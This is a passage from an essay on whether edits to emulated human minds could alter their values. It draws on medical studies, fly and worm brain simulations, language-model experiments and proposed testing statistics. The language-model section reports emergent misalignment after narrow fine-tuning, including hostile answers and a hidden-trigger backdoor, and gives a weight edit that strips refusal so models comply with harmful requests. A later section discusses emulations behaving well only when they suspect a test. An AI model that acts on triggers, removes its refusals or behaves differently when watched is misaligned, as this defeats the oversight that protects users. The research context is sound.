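Merner and colleagues asked patients before surgery which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. The answers included kindness, humour, integrity and intelligence. Forty-nine patients and their partners or other carers rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before the operation and six and 12 months after it. On average, the ratings rose, although the early case reports would have suggested a fall.

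Many patients changed more than the average suggests. Twenty-seven of the 49 changed how much they valued at least one thing by one standard deviation or more. There were 38 increases and five decreases, with the decreases in four patients. The carers' ratings gave nearly the same totals. Anyone guaranteeing that an emulated worker's values had stayed the same would have to count increases as changes, even if they were welcome.

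The five decreases may be due to chance. Patients' average ratings at six and 12 months correlated at 0.83. If the SD is the spread among patients, a correlation of that size means about 4 or 5 per cent of ratings, or six or seven of the 147, would drop by one SD or more by chance. The 38 increases are too many to explain this way. But the study had no comparison group of patients who went without surgery, so the increases could still reflect relief or hope.

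By contrast, patients and relatives in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) reported lower conscientiousness and higher neuroticism overall. The study covered 32 patients, 17 with stimulation and 15 with a pump that delivers levodopa. Parkinson's itself and the drugs for it can also alter personality, as *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (2025) notes, so without an untreated group it is hard to tell how much of the change the electrodes caused. Researchers still disagree about how common harmful changes are. Merner and colleagues' study is the better designed of the two to detect them, but it took place at one hospital and asked about characteristics, which include physical and mental abilities as well as values.

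### Precision and reversal

Finer software edits might have fewer off-target effects than drugs, implants or brain damage, but scaling down the medical results can't tell us how many fewer. Halving a drug's dose isn't equivalent to editing half the connections in a pathway, and a precise edit could alter a mechanism that no drug or injury has affected on its own.

Doctors can sometimes remove the cause of a change in values by stopping a drug, switching off a stimulator or cutting out a tumour. In the European survey, most impulsive behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among those still taking them. This is consistent with recovery, but the survey compared different people. Removing the cause also doesn't undo what the patient has learned and done in the meantime. Psilocybin volunteers still reported changed values almost three months after the drug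 had left their bodies. An operator who undid an edit but kept the emulation's later memories, instead of restoring a saved state, would be in much the same position as a doctor who stops a drug.

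## Experiments on simulated animal brains and language models

Unlike doctors, researchers who work on computer networks can compare an altered copy with an untouched one. They now do this with simulated fly brains and language models, though neither is a good stand-in for an emulated person. Simulated fly brains follow the wiring of a real brain, but flies have reflexes and appetites rather than values in the human sense. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, work quite differently from brains, but they answer questions about right and wrong, so an experimenter can check whether a small change to a model has altered its answers.

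### Switching a fly's neurons on and off

The fly experiments are based on a map of the whole adult fruit fly brain, published in 2024 as *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a running model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. When a neuron fires, it raises the voltage of each neuron it excites and lowers the voltage of each neuron it inhibits, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. The team took every setting from earlier work on flies except the strength per synapse.

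The experimenters then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. The motor neuron fired in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled strengths.

For a harder test, the team bred living flies in which light would activate chosen neurons, and tried 106 types of cell from the feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. Four of the other 95 also did. The model was correct for 95 per cent of the cell types, but guessing that none would have an effect would have been correct for 87 per cent. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. Excluding these 106 cell types, most of which were inactive, the figure was 84 per cent.

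Switching a neuron off is closer to the edits that worry people, but these tests covered only a few neurons. Earlier experiments had found five types of neuron that a fly needs in order to respond to sugar, and the model identified three. It did better with water, where experiments in living flies confirmed five of the six neurons it predicted were necessary and four of the five it predicted were unnecessary. Silencing a neuron generally had the most effect when the taste signal was weak, because a strong signal could reach the muscles by other routes. For the same reason, an operator who tested an edited emulation only on easy moral cases might miss damage.

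The model also correctly predicted effects that someone reading the wiring map would have got wrong. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal. Testing an edit on a copy may therefore predict its effects better than reasoning from the wiring map.

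Some of the model's failures have known causes. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect, whereas in a living brain it would quieten cells that were already active. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that can act far from the synapse. It failed to predict the role of one cell type, Usnea, in feeding. When the team disabled a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, only in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

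### Turning a preference around

A fly's attraction to a smell is a little closer to a priority than proboscis extension, which is a reflex, because the attraction competes with other tendencies and learning can reverse it. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord inside a virtual body. They kept Shiu's settings and did no training. The simulated fly found its way round obstacles to 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When they rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections, the fly found 18 per cent.

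The team edited the model's mushroom body, a region where flies learn about smells. Some of its output neurons drive approach and others drive avoidance, and the team calls the balance between them the valence. In a living fly, dopamine weakens certain synapses onto these neurons when a smell comes with something unpleasant. The team imposed the same weakening on the model. The approach neurons' output fell from 103 spikes per time step to 37, the avoidance neurons' output hardly changed, and the valence went from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour before the change, but afterwards they turned away from it and none reached it.

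The flies' behaviour did not change in proportion to the strength of the edit. At a low learning rate, the valence fell to 0.44 and all 20 flies still reached the odour. At three times that rate, it fell to −0.21 and none did. The first edit had already removed about two thirds of the preference, but someone who watched only where the flies went would have seen no effect from it and a complete reversal from the second.

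Off-target effects were larger when two odours shared receptor channels, a pattern the experimenters could have forecast. They trained an adjusted version of the network on one odour and then measured its response to another. If the odours shared no receptor channels, the response to the second weakened by 13 to 28 per cent as much as the response to the first, depending on the strength of training. If they shared three channels out of five, it weakened by 70 to 96 per cent as much. Changing one of a person's concerns might likewise most affect other concerns that use many of the same neurons, but nobody knows how human values overlap in this sense.

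In the same experiment, an edit seemed to work for the wrong reason. About two thirds of the mushroom body's main cells in the unadjusted network fired even with no odour present. The flies therefore learned to avoid the odour almost as well when the team gave the dopamine signal without it, because the weakening did not depend on the odour. The flies learned from the pairing of odour and dopamine only after the team scaled down one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength.

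The number of neurons removed was a poor guide to the harm. With a random 20 per cent of their neurons removed, the flies still reached 2.5 of three odour sources on average. When the team instead removed the 1 per cent with the most synapses, the flies reached none, mainly because their legs hardly moved. In another test, the team removed the mushroom body and then manually held the valence at a normal level. The flies approached odours again, but the repair did not return the whole brain to normal. One of the neurons that steer the flies away from oncoming objects stayed well below its usual activity.

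These results depend on two rules that the team wrote to connect the brain to the body. The network supplies the valence, and one of the rules turns it into steering. When the team replaced the balance with a sum of all the output neurons, 19 of 20 trained flies still went to the odour, although the same synapses had weakened. The reversal therefore depends partly on how the team chose to read the network.

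Comparisons with scrambled wiring need similar care. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated foragers for 600 generations, some with a compressed fly brain and some with randomised versions of it. The real wiring did no better than the randomised versions on the main measure, which was chosen in advance. But two common ways of randomising the wiring send over 10 per cent of the smell output straight to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012 per cent in the real fly, so the scrambled network isn't a neutral control. Park's and Minnick's results can both be right, because Park's foragers could adapt to their wiring, while Minnick's flies had no training.

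### What a ready-made body can hide

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and ate. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company, where Shiu now works, connected his brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body, and turns it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. People chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and the visual activity shown in the video had little influence on what the fly did.

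Critics objected that the behavior came mostly from the body rather than the simulated brain. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body's built-in routines can turn even badly timed signals into a normal step. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment that supports the objection, in which a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton linked a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained the link until the body walked.

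Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the model was not a full copy of a fly, and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon Systems also acknowledges that learning, hunger and other internal states are largely missing. For anyone interested in editing emulated minds, the demonstration is mostly a warning that if the walking controllers can make a worm's brain look like a fly's, they can also make a damaged fly brain look healthy. A well-made virtual body and good conversational habits could similarly hide damage to an emulated person's brain.

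### Signals that the wiring leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* provides the most direct test of whether wiring predicts signalling. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 living worms and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the worm's head. They then simulated the same activations with a model built from the wiring map.

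Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger real ones, but the predictions were poor overall. R², the usual measure of fit, is 1 for perfect predictions. Here it was below 0, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. The team then adjusted the strength and sign of every known connection in the model to match the measurements, and the fit improved but remained poor.

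Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to their targets. Signalling in mutant worms that lack a protein for releasing many of these chemicals matched the wiring map somewhat better than signalling in normal worms did. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of this "wireless" signalling and finds it dense and widespread. An emulation built from synapses alone would omit it, so an operator could not edit it or see how other edits affected it.

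For many pairs of neurons, the response to activating the same neuron also varied between occasions, in size and sometimes in direction. Randi and colleagues presume that this reflects the worm's current state and recent history, along with differences between animals. If human brains are similar, the effect of an edit may depend on when someone makes it, and testing it on a copy in one mood may not predict the result in another.

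These findings and the fly model's 91 per cent come from different tasks, so they may not conflict. Shiu's team mostly asked whether a signal would get through along short routes from the senses to the muscles, while Randi's team asked how large the response would be between almost any two neurons. Human values probably depend less on short fixed routes than feeding does, and more on the slow chemical signalling that both models leave out, so the worm result may be the better guide to how hard it would be to predict the effects of editing those values.

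### Three ways of changing a language model

A language model consists of billions of stored numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to text. As it processes text, it computes temporary numbers called activations. Researchers can change the model's behavior by training it further, altering its activations, or editing its weights directly. Each method corresponds to a different thing someone might do to an emulation.

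| Change to the model | What it alters | Nearest equivalent in an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on examples | Many weights, through a learning rule | Intensive schooling that the emulation can't refuse |
| Steering | Activations, only while it is applied | A drug, or an electrode that can be switched off |
| Direct weight edit | Chosen weights, by calculation | Rewriting chosen synapses |

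Further training of a language model is only loosely comparable to changing an emulated mind. The training program adjusts the weights to make each example answer more likely, and the model can't reject a lesson as a person can. Training is somewhere between ordinary learning and a direct edit, and is perhaps closest to learning in a brain whose plasticity rules someone has loosened.

### Bad code and bad conduct

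Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The team then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers recommended that machines enslave humanity. On a wider set of questions, which the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

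The controls help to show what caused the change. A model trained on secure code did not become hostile, so training on code alone was not responsible. A model trained on the same insecure code did not become hostile either when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The change apparently depended on what supplying the code implied about the assistant, rather than on the code itself. A "jailbroken" model, trained to comply with harmful requests, obeyed such requests far more often than the insecure-code model, which usually refused them but gave more hostile answers to innocent questions.

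In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The model then gave bad answers about half the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1 per cent of the time when it was not. Anyone who tested this model without knowing the marker would almost certainly have judged it normal.

The paper later appeared in *Nature*, with rates of up to about 50 per cent in the most affected models. Other groups have reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained several families of open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and almost all the answers were coherent. In the open model used for comparison,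 training on insecure code had produced only about 6 per cent misaligned answers, and a third of the model's answers were incoherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, which is very small by current standards.

By the definition used for emulations, this change was only partly predictable. Once the first result was known, researchers could predict the direction of the change in a new model. They had much less success predicting its size, which ranged from almost nothing to half of all answers depending on the model, the data and the questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the activations a test question produced in the original model could predict how well aligned the answer would be after the narrow training. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong example of a model that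 learned the narrow task equally well without the broad change.

The change in behaviour was at least easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI largely restored the behaviour of affected models by training them on a few hundred good examples. This further training does not return the weights to their old values, so some of the earlier change could remain undetected by the tests.

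### Finding a direction for a trait

Some traits correspond fairly well to a direction in a model's activations, which gives researchers a way to measure and push them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe a method in *Persona Vectors*, a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The experimenter names a trait, such as evil, and describes it in a sentence or two. A second model writes pairs of opposite instructions, one telling the model under study to show the trait and the other telling it not to, together with questions that would bring the trait out. The experimenter collects answers under both instructions and averages the activations in each set. The difference between the two averages,

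v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it,

is the persona vector. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing makes the trait stronger, and subtracting it makes the trait weaker.

The study used two open models with seven or eight billion weights and concentrated on evil, sycophancy (flattering agreement) and making up facts. Researchers trained the models on many datasets, some designed to produce one of these traits and others containing ordinary mistakes, for example in mathematics. How far training moved a model along a persona vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards. Squaring those figures suggests that movement along the vector accounted for 58 to 94 per cent of the variation in how strongly the trained models showed the trait.

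Those correlations describe models after training. To predict a shift beforehand, the team measured how much further along the vector each training answer lay than the untrained model's own answer to the same question. The average difference over a dataset also predicted the later trait well. The same measure identified individual examples likely to cause a shift, including some that a reader would not have found objectionable.

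If something similar worked for emulations, operators could compare a planned course of experience with what the emulation would have done anyway, and estimate how the experience would change her. They would first have to name the trait, so a search for only evil and flattery would miss a fading concern for strangers. The method also relies on the model acting out both versions of a trait on command, and a person told to be cruel for an hour might produce the brain activity of someone pretending to be cruel.

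Steering a trained model away from a bad trait while it was answering questions tended to reduce its general ability. The team got better results by steering the model towards the trait during training and stopping afterwards. Because the steering already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the weights. A rough medical equivalent would be giving a patient a drug during an upsetting experience to reduce its lasting effects.

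### Editing the weights directly

Sometimes researchers can make a large, deliberate change to a model's conduct with one simple edit. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. In each, they found a direction r in the activations that differed between harmful and harmless requests. They then replaced every matrix of weights W that writes to the model's main stream of activations with

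W′ = W − rrᵀW,

where r has length 1. This removes from the output of W whatever part lies along r, so the model can no longer produce activity in that direction. The edited models complied with most harmful requests. Their scores on most standard tests of ability hardly changed, though they became consistently worse at a test of avoiding common falsehoods.

This is probably the closest any existing experiment has come to changing specific values while leaving competence intact. It used only two sets of requests and some arithmetic, without retraining or a theory of ethics. However, the companies had added refusal late in training, so it may be easier to remove than something a network learned alongside everything else.

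Most research on weight editing concerns facts, such as the name of a country's prime minister. An editor calculates a small change to the weights that should alter the model's answer about that fact and little else. One such edit usually does limited harm. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made many edits in succession with two common methods. At first the model slowly lost earlier edits and some of its ability at other tasks. Then a further edit could make it suddenly lose most of both.

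*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared several editing methods and models and found a similar limit. Most methods preserved a model's general abilities for only a few dozen edits, though larger models' abilities declined less. The edits were meant only to change facts, but they also made models less safe, including models trained to be safe. This is an off-target effect on something like values, and checking whether the new facts were correct would not have revealed it.

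Newer methods reduce the damage. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts each edit to changes that leave the model's responses to a sample of other facts unaffected, and models then survive many more edits. This protects only what the sample represents. Without a similar safeguard, operators who worked through Hanson's 1,000 tweaks could cause the same cumulative damage to an emulation.

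### Where the comparison with brains fails

Language models and brains have little in common beyond being large networks that nobody fully understands. Schons compares them to an aeroplane and a bird, which both fly but by different means. A typical language model passes signals through a fixed series of layers for each piece of text, while a brain has loops everywhere, dozens of chemical messengers and many kinds of cell. The rates in these experiments therefore can't be applied to emulated minds. For example, the 20 per cent rate of hostile answers after training on bad code can't be used to estimate how many emulated programmers would become hostile.

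Models' priorities, if they have any, also come from a different source than an emulation's. A model first learns to continue text by a vast number of writers, good and bad, and later training makes it answer as one helpful character. Narrow training on bad code may make it answer as a different character it had already learned to imitate. A person has had one character for decades, supported by genes, habits and friends, which could make an emulation's values much harder to shift by accident. On the other hand, the same models still gave acceptable answers most of the time after the bad training. A person who endorsed enslaving humanity in one conversation out of five would probably have other problems besides changed values.

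Most language models stop learning when training ends, so an edited model will have the same weights a year later. An emulated person would go on learning, which might repair a bad edit. It might also entrench the edit, if she chose friends and jobs that suited her altered priorities. Experiments on fixed networks don't capture either process, and neither do experiments on Eon's simulated fly, which hardly learns.

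Finally, a language model has no hunger, fatigue or hormones, whereas much of what people care about comes from having a body that can be hurt. An edit that dulled an emulated person's pain might also weaken her sympathy for other people's pain. Experiments on language models can't test this, and neither can experiments on the virtual flies, which have bodies but nothing we would call sympathy.

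## Testing whether an edit has changed a mind's values

Operators could give the same test to edited and unedited copies of an emulated person, as researchers already do with simulated flies and language models. Shulman suggested in 2010 that exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the software would give a clear picture of an emulation's loyalties. He wanted a way to produce workers with trusted motives, but operators could use the same methods to check an edit.

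### Criteria for judging an emulation

Neuroscientists have not yet agreed how to test an emulation, let alone an edit to one. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as predictions of neural activity. They also propose rating emulations on how much of a personality they have, whether they behave correctly in unfamiliar situations, and whether they can learn over seconds, days or years. After the publicity about Eon's virtual fly, the Carboncopies Foundation called for a scientific discussion of success criteria, which it argues depend on what an emulation is for. For example, an emulation good enough for studying epilepsy might be useless for testing whether an edit makes people less kind.

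Sandberg and Bostrom describe several levels of success. At one level, the emulation's activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other brain. This is a low bar for values, because a woman who had become somewhat crueller would still be more like her old self than like a stranger. At another level, the emulation can fill a particular social role, such as a job. In the limiting case, it would pass a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original person cannot tell whether an answer came from the person or the emulation.

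A good imitation can nearly pass a test of a person's opinions without copying any of the person's brain. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a language model interviews with 1,052 American adults, along with some of their survey answers, and asked it to predict their other answers. The model was right 72.8 per cent of the time, while the people themselves repeated their answers 79.5 per cent of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3 per cent. The interviews and surveys did not help the model predict what people did in games played for real money, so a test of values should include choices that require giving something up.

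*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. Its battery of tests would measure the network's activity, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise, and also the emulation's memory, planning, language, social understanding and helpfulness. The goal is to match the original, not to score high, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too. Linssen and Koene regard passing even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient.

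### A procedure for testing an edit

These proposals are for comparing an emulation with a brain, but most of the tests could also compare an edited emulation with an unedited one. The procedure below combines them, though nobody has tried it.

Before the edit, testers would record a baseline of the emulation's values using questionnaires, moral dilemmas and choices with real consequences, such as the trade between money and electric shocks in the citalopram experiment. Linssen and Koene suggest testing immediately after uploading, because losing a biological body could itself change someone's needs, desires and goals. Testers would need another baseline just before the edit, or they might attribute earlier changes to the edit.

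People's moral judgments vary from one test to the next, which makes them a noisy baseline for detecting the effects of an edit. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people twice, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. Forty-nine per cent of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent moved from one side of the scale to the other. This second figure ranged from 8 to 20 per cent depending on the dilemma, so testers should choose dilemmas that people answer consistently. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that people would be less likely to remember the stories. Testers could prevent an emulation from remembering earlier sessions by starting each session from the same saved state.

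**Reference copies.** Testers would start several copies from one saved state and edit only some of them. They would need more than one unedited copy to see how much copies differ without an edit. All the copies should run with the same simulated body and numerical settings. Linssen and Koene note that updating a simulation in time steps that are too long can make its neurons fire together artificially, and testers might mistake the result for an effect of the edit. It would also help if the copies didn't know which of them had been edited. An operator could pause every copy for the same length of time and edit only half of them, whereas the volunteers in the psilocybin trial almost certainly knew when they had taken the drug.

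Testers should put all the copies through the same situations, including some that the designers of the edit have never seen. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) similarly recommends building a model of human behaviour from one set of disturbances and testing it on another. It notes that a model with the wrong structure may still look correct if the test covers only a narrow range.

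Testers would record each copy's internal activity during these situations and look for differences that do not show in the copies' behavior.

The copies would live for subjective months or years in similar surroundings and then take the tests again.

### How much the results could show

All the test results in this part are invented for illustration. Suppose the unedited copies give the baseline answer to 95 per cent of 200 dilemmas and the edited copies to 88 per cent, taking the majority answer within each group. If n is the number of dilemmas and p and q are the two rates, the standard error of the gap, the typical size of a chance error in it, is

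√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n).

The standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the 7-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors. If the edit had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one test in 90.

The same gap would be weaker evidence of a change in values if the emulation were as inconsistent as the people in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. About a quarter of the participants' ratings changed sides or moved on to or off the midpoint of the scale. If the unedited copies matched the baseline 75 per cent of the time and the edited copies 68 per cent, the gap would be about 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

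The direction of the changes also matters. If 20 of the edited copies' 24 departures from the baseline were less generous and four were more generous, testers would have good evidence that a particular value had changed. If departures were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would happen only about once in 650 tests.

A test that finds no difference may just be too small. If the edited copies' true rate were 92 per cent rather than 95, testers who used 200 dilemmas and required a gap of about two standard errors would miss the change roughly three times in four. To detect it four times in five, they would need about 1,050 dilemmas.

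Testers should keep the original reference copies and compare each version with them, not only with the version before. Suppose the match rate starts at 95 per cent and every edit lowers it by one percentage point. The first edit would produce a gap of less than half a standard error, and comparing neighbouring versions might never reveal the decline. After ten edits, the match rate would be 85 per cent, and a comparison with the original would show a gap of about 3.4 standard errors.

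Testers would hope to see no serious failures, such as betraying a friend for money. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a rule that medical researchers use to interpret this kind of result. If an adverse event never happens among n patients, the upper 95 per cent limit on its true rate is about 3/n. With no failures in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be close to 1 per cent, because a mind that failed 1 per cent of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The true rate may also be far lower, since the rule gives only an upper limit.

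The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If only 30 of the 300 trials gave the emulation real power over someone else, the limit for those situations would be about 10 per cent.

These calculations apply only to independent trials, and copying makes it easy to count the same trial many times. If the software contains no random element, 300 copies that start from the same state and receive the same inputs will all do the same thing, so testers will learn no more from them than from one. Random noise would make the copies differ, but perhaps only when a choice was nearly balanced. If the 300 trials consist of 30 copies in each of ten situations, and copies in the same situation always act alike, testers have only ten independent trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

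Testers could get closer to 300 independent trials by varying the situation, the emulation's mood and what had happened to her earlier that day. But all the trials would still involve one person's mind, so they would be weak evidence of how the same edit would affect somebody else. Giving a drug to one patient 300 times would be similarly weak evidence of how it affects other patients.

Even good tests could eventually miss a bad edit. Suppose each edit has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious value shift, and testers miss one such shift in five. The chance of a missed shift is then 1 per cent per edit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one missed shift in 100 edits is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, testers would have to reduce the chance per edit to about 0.05 per cent.

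Running more trials on one edited mind cannot show how often testers approve a bad edit. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest checking methods for reconstructing brains from scans by trying them on artificial data where the right answer is known. Testers could similarly edit some copies of a mind in ways expected to change their values, and see whether colleagues who weren't told which copies these were could identify them. A digital version of citalopram would be an obvious candidate, since the drug raised the price that volunteers put on a stranger's pain. If the colleagues found all of 300 varied and independent shifts, the true miss rate would probably be below 1 per cent. This would bring the risk per edit down to the required 0.05 per cent, but only if accidental shifts were as easy to find as deliberate ones. The test would also mean deliberately altering the values of many copies, which may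 have moral standing.

### What behavioural tests would miss

Some values show only in unusual circumstances. An edit might make an office worker willing to exploit people under her control, but if she has no power over anybody, she could pass years of ordinary tests before someone put her in charge of a company. If one choice in 10,000 would reveal the change, a random set of 300 choices has about a 3 per cent chance of including such a choice. Testers can stage the revealing circumstances, but only if they think of them.

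These scenarios may also be difficult to stage convincingly, more because of the events than the surroundings. It would be hard, for example, to give a junior accountant control of an army without making her wonder why. Convincing surroundings would be easier to provide. Sandberg and Bostrom think that video-game technology might already be adequate for testing, and they cite research in which people accepted changes of 20 per cent in an object's length when they weren't paying attention to it, and 3 per cent when they were.

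An emulation who realises she is being tested may behave better than usual because she is polite, afraid of deletion or eager to be released. Edited and unedited copies would both have these reasons to behave well, so comparing them might show no difference even if they would act differently in private. Starting from a saved state removes any memory of earlier tests, but an emulation who knew such tests were common could still be suspicious of an unusual temptation. Linssen and Koene observe that people sometimes fake good or bad results, exaggerate or answer carelessly, and that test designers can include checks for exaggeration and inconsistency. These checks are less likely to catch someone whose false answers are consistent.

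Slow effects are easier to find if testers can wait. In the earlier model of drift, an edit might raise the share of a deviation that carries over from one year to the next from 90 to 99 per cent. Edited and unedited copies would still have the same spread of values after one subjective year. After ten years, testers with perfect measurements would need about 70 copies of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At a thousand times human speed, those ten years would take less than four days. But copies kept in a quiet test world might not develop as they would among colleagues, rivals and lovers.

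Because an edited emulation may sincerely prefer her new values, testers could not rely on her verdict. They could instead use a version of Sandberg and Bostrom's personalised Turing test, in which a close friend sees pairs of answers, one from an edited copy and one from an unedited copy, and tries to pick out the edited copy's. A friend who could not tell the copies apart would be right in about 50 of 100 pairs, with a standard error of five, so 60 correct answers would suggest a real difference. An unedited copy could also act as the judge. She would probably know better than any friend what she would have said, but she might object to improvements as well as to harmful changes.

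### What inspection would require

Inspecting an emulation could reveal changes that behavioural tests miss, and its makers would have access to every part of it. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists this access among the advantages of emulation, along with the ability to repeat a computation exactly and to compare versions that differ in one component. Immediately after an edit, testers could compare the edited file with the original and see every number that had changed. Once the two copies had run for a while, noise and chaotic dynamics would make many other numbers differ too.

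Comparing an emulation before and after an edit would involve a great many numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of individual spiking neurons would have about 10¹⁵ connections and fill 8,000 terabytes. No labels would show which connections encode a value such as honesty, and one value might depend on millions of them. Linssen and Koene say nobody can yet generally decode what patterns of firing mean, and Schons says we don't understand how the firing of neurons relates to personality.

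To tell whether an edit has changed an emulation's values, testers would need a map from patterns of activity to values. To make one for generosity, they could record the emulation during many choices in which generosity mattered and many similar choices in which it did not, then look for a consistent difference. Researchers find persona vectors in language models in a similar way. The testers would have to check the map on new choices, because a search through enough patterns will find some that fit by chance. Likewise, if they compared a million patterns before and after an edit and flagged any difference that chance would produce once in a thousand comparisons, they would flag about 1,000 even if the edit had done nothing.

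They would also need to show that the pattern helps produce generous choices rather than merely accompanying them. They could strengthen or suppress it in a copy and see whether her choices changed as predicted. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) describes a related check for software modelled on the brain, in which researchers disable part of the program and compare the result with the effects of mental illness or brain injury. For example, testers could silence an emulation's ventromedial prefrontal cortex and see whether she became more willing to approve of personal harm, as the patients of Koenigs and colleagues were. If she did not, they would have reason to doubt that her moral judgements worked like a human's.

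A map made before an edit might be inaccurate afterwards. In the simulated fly, weakening synapses either turned the fly away from an odour or left it attracted, depending on how the team converted the output neurons' activity into steering. An edit to a person might leave the activity associated with generosity unchanged but alter how the rest of her brain responds to it. Inspectors using the old map would wrongly conclude that she was as generous as before. To make a new map, they would need to observe her choices again, so inspection could not replace behavioural tests.

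Inspecting an emulation's brain activity could help when her conduct is misleading. If she suspected a test and gave a kind answer she did not mean, her brain activity might resemble what inspectors had recorded when she was lying. To recognise the lie, they would need recordings of statements they already knew to be lies, and some evidence that the edit had not changed her brain activity when she lies.

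## Technical safeguards before and after an edit

Tests can reveal a bad edit only after somebody has made it, so operators would also want to prevent bad edits and undo the ones that get through. Software companies already do both by restricting who can change a program, trying each change on a few machines first, and keeping backups. These methods would be harder to apply to an emulated person because her software also changes as she learns, and the copies used in a trial may have moral standing.

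### Signatures and logs

A Gizmodo article on the ethics of emulation warns that emulated people could be copied, edited or instantly erased, and that criminals might trade in bootleg copies. The usual defence against tampering is a digital signature. The operator uses a secret key to compute a short code from the emulation's whole file. Before a computer runs the file, it checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone has changed even one connection strength, the check fails and the file doesn't run.

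Authorised edits would go into a log. Each entry would contain a fingerprint of the entry before it, so deleting or rewriting an entry would leave a mismatch. Investigators who later found a value shift could see who had changed what, and when.

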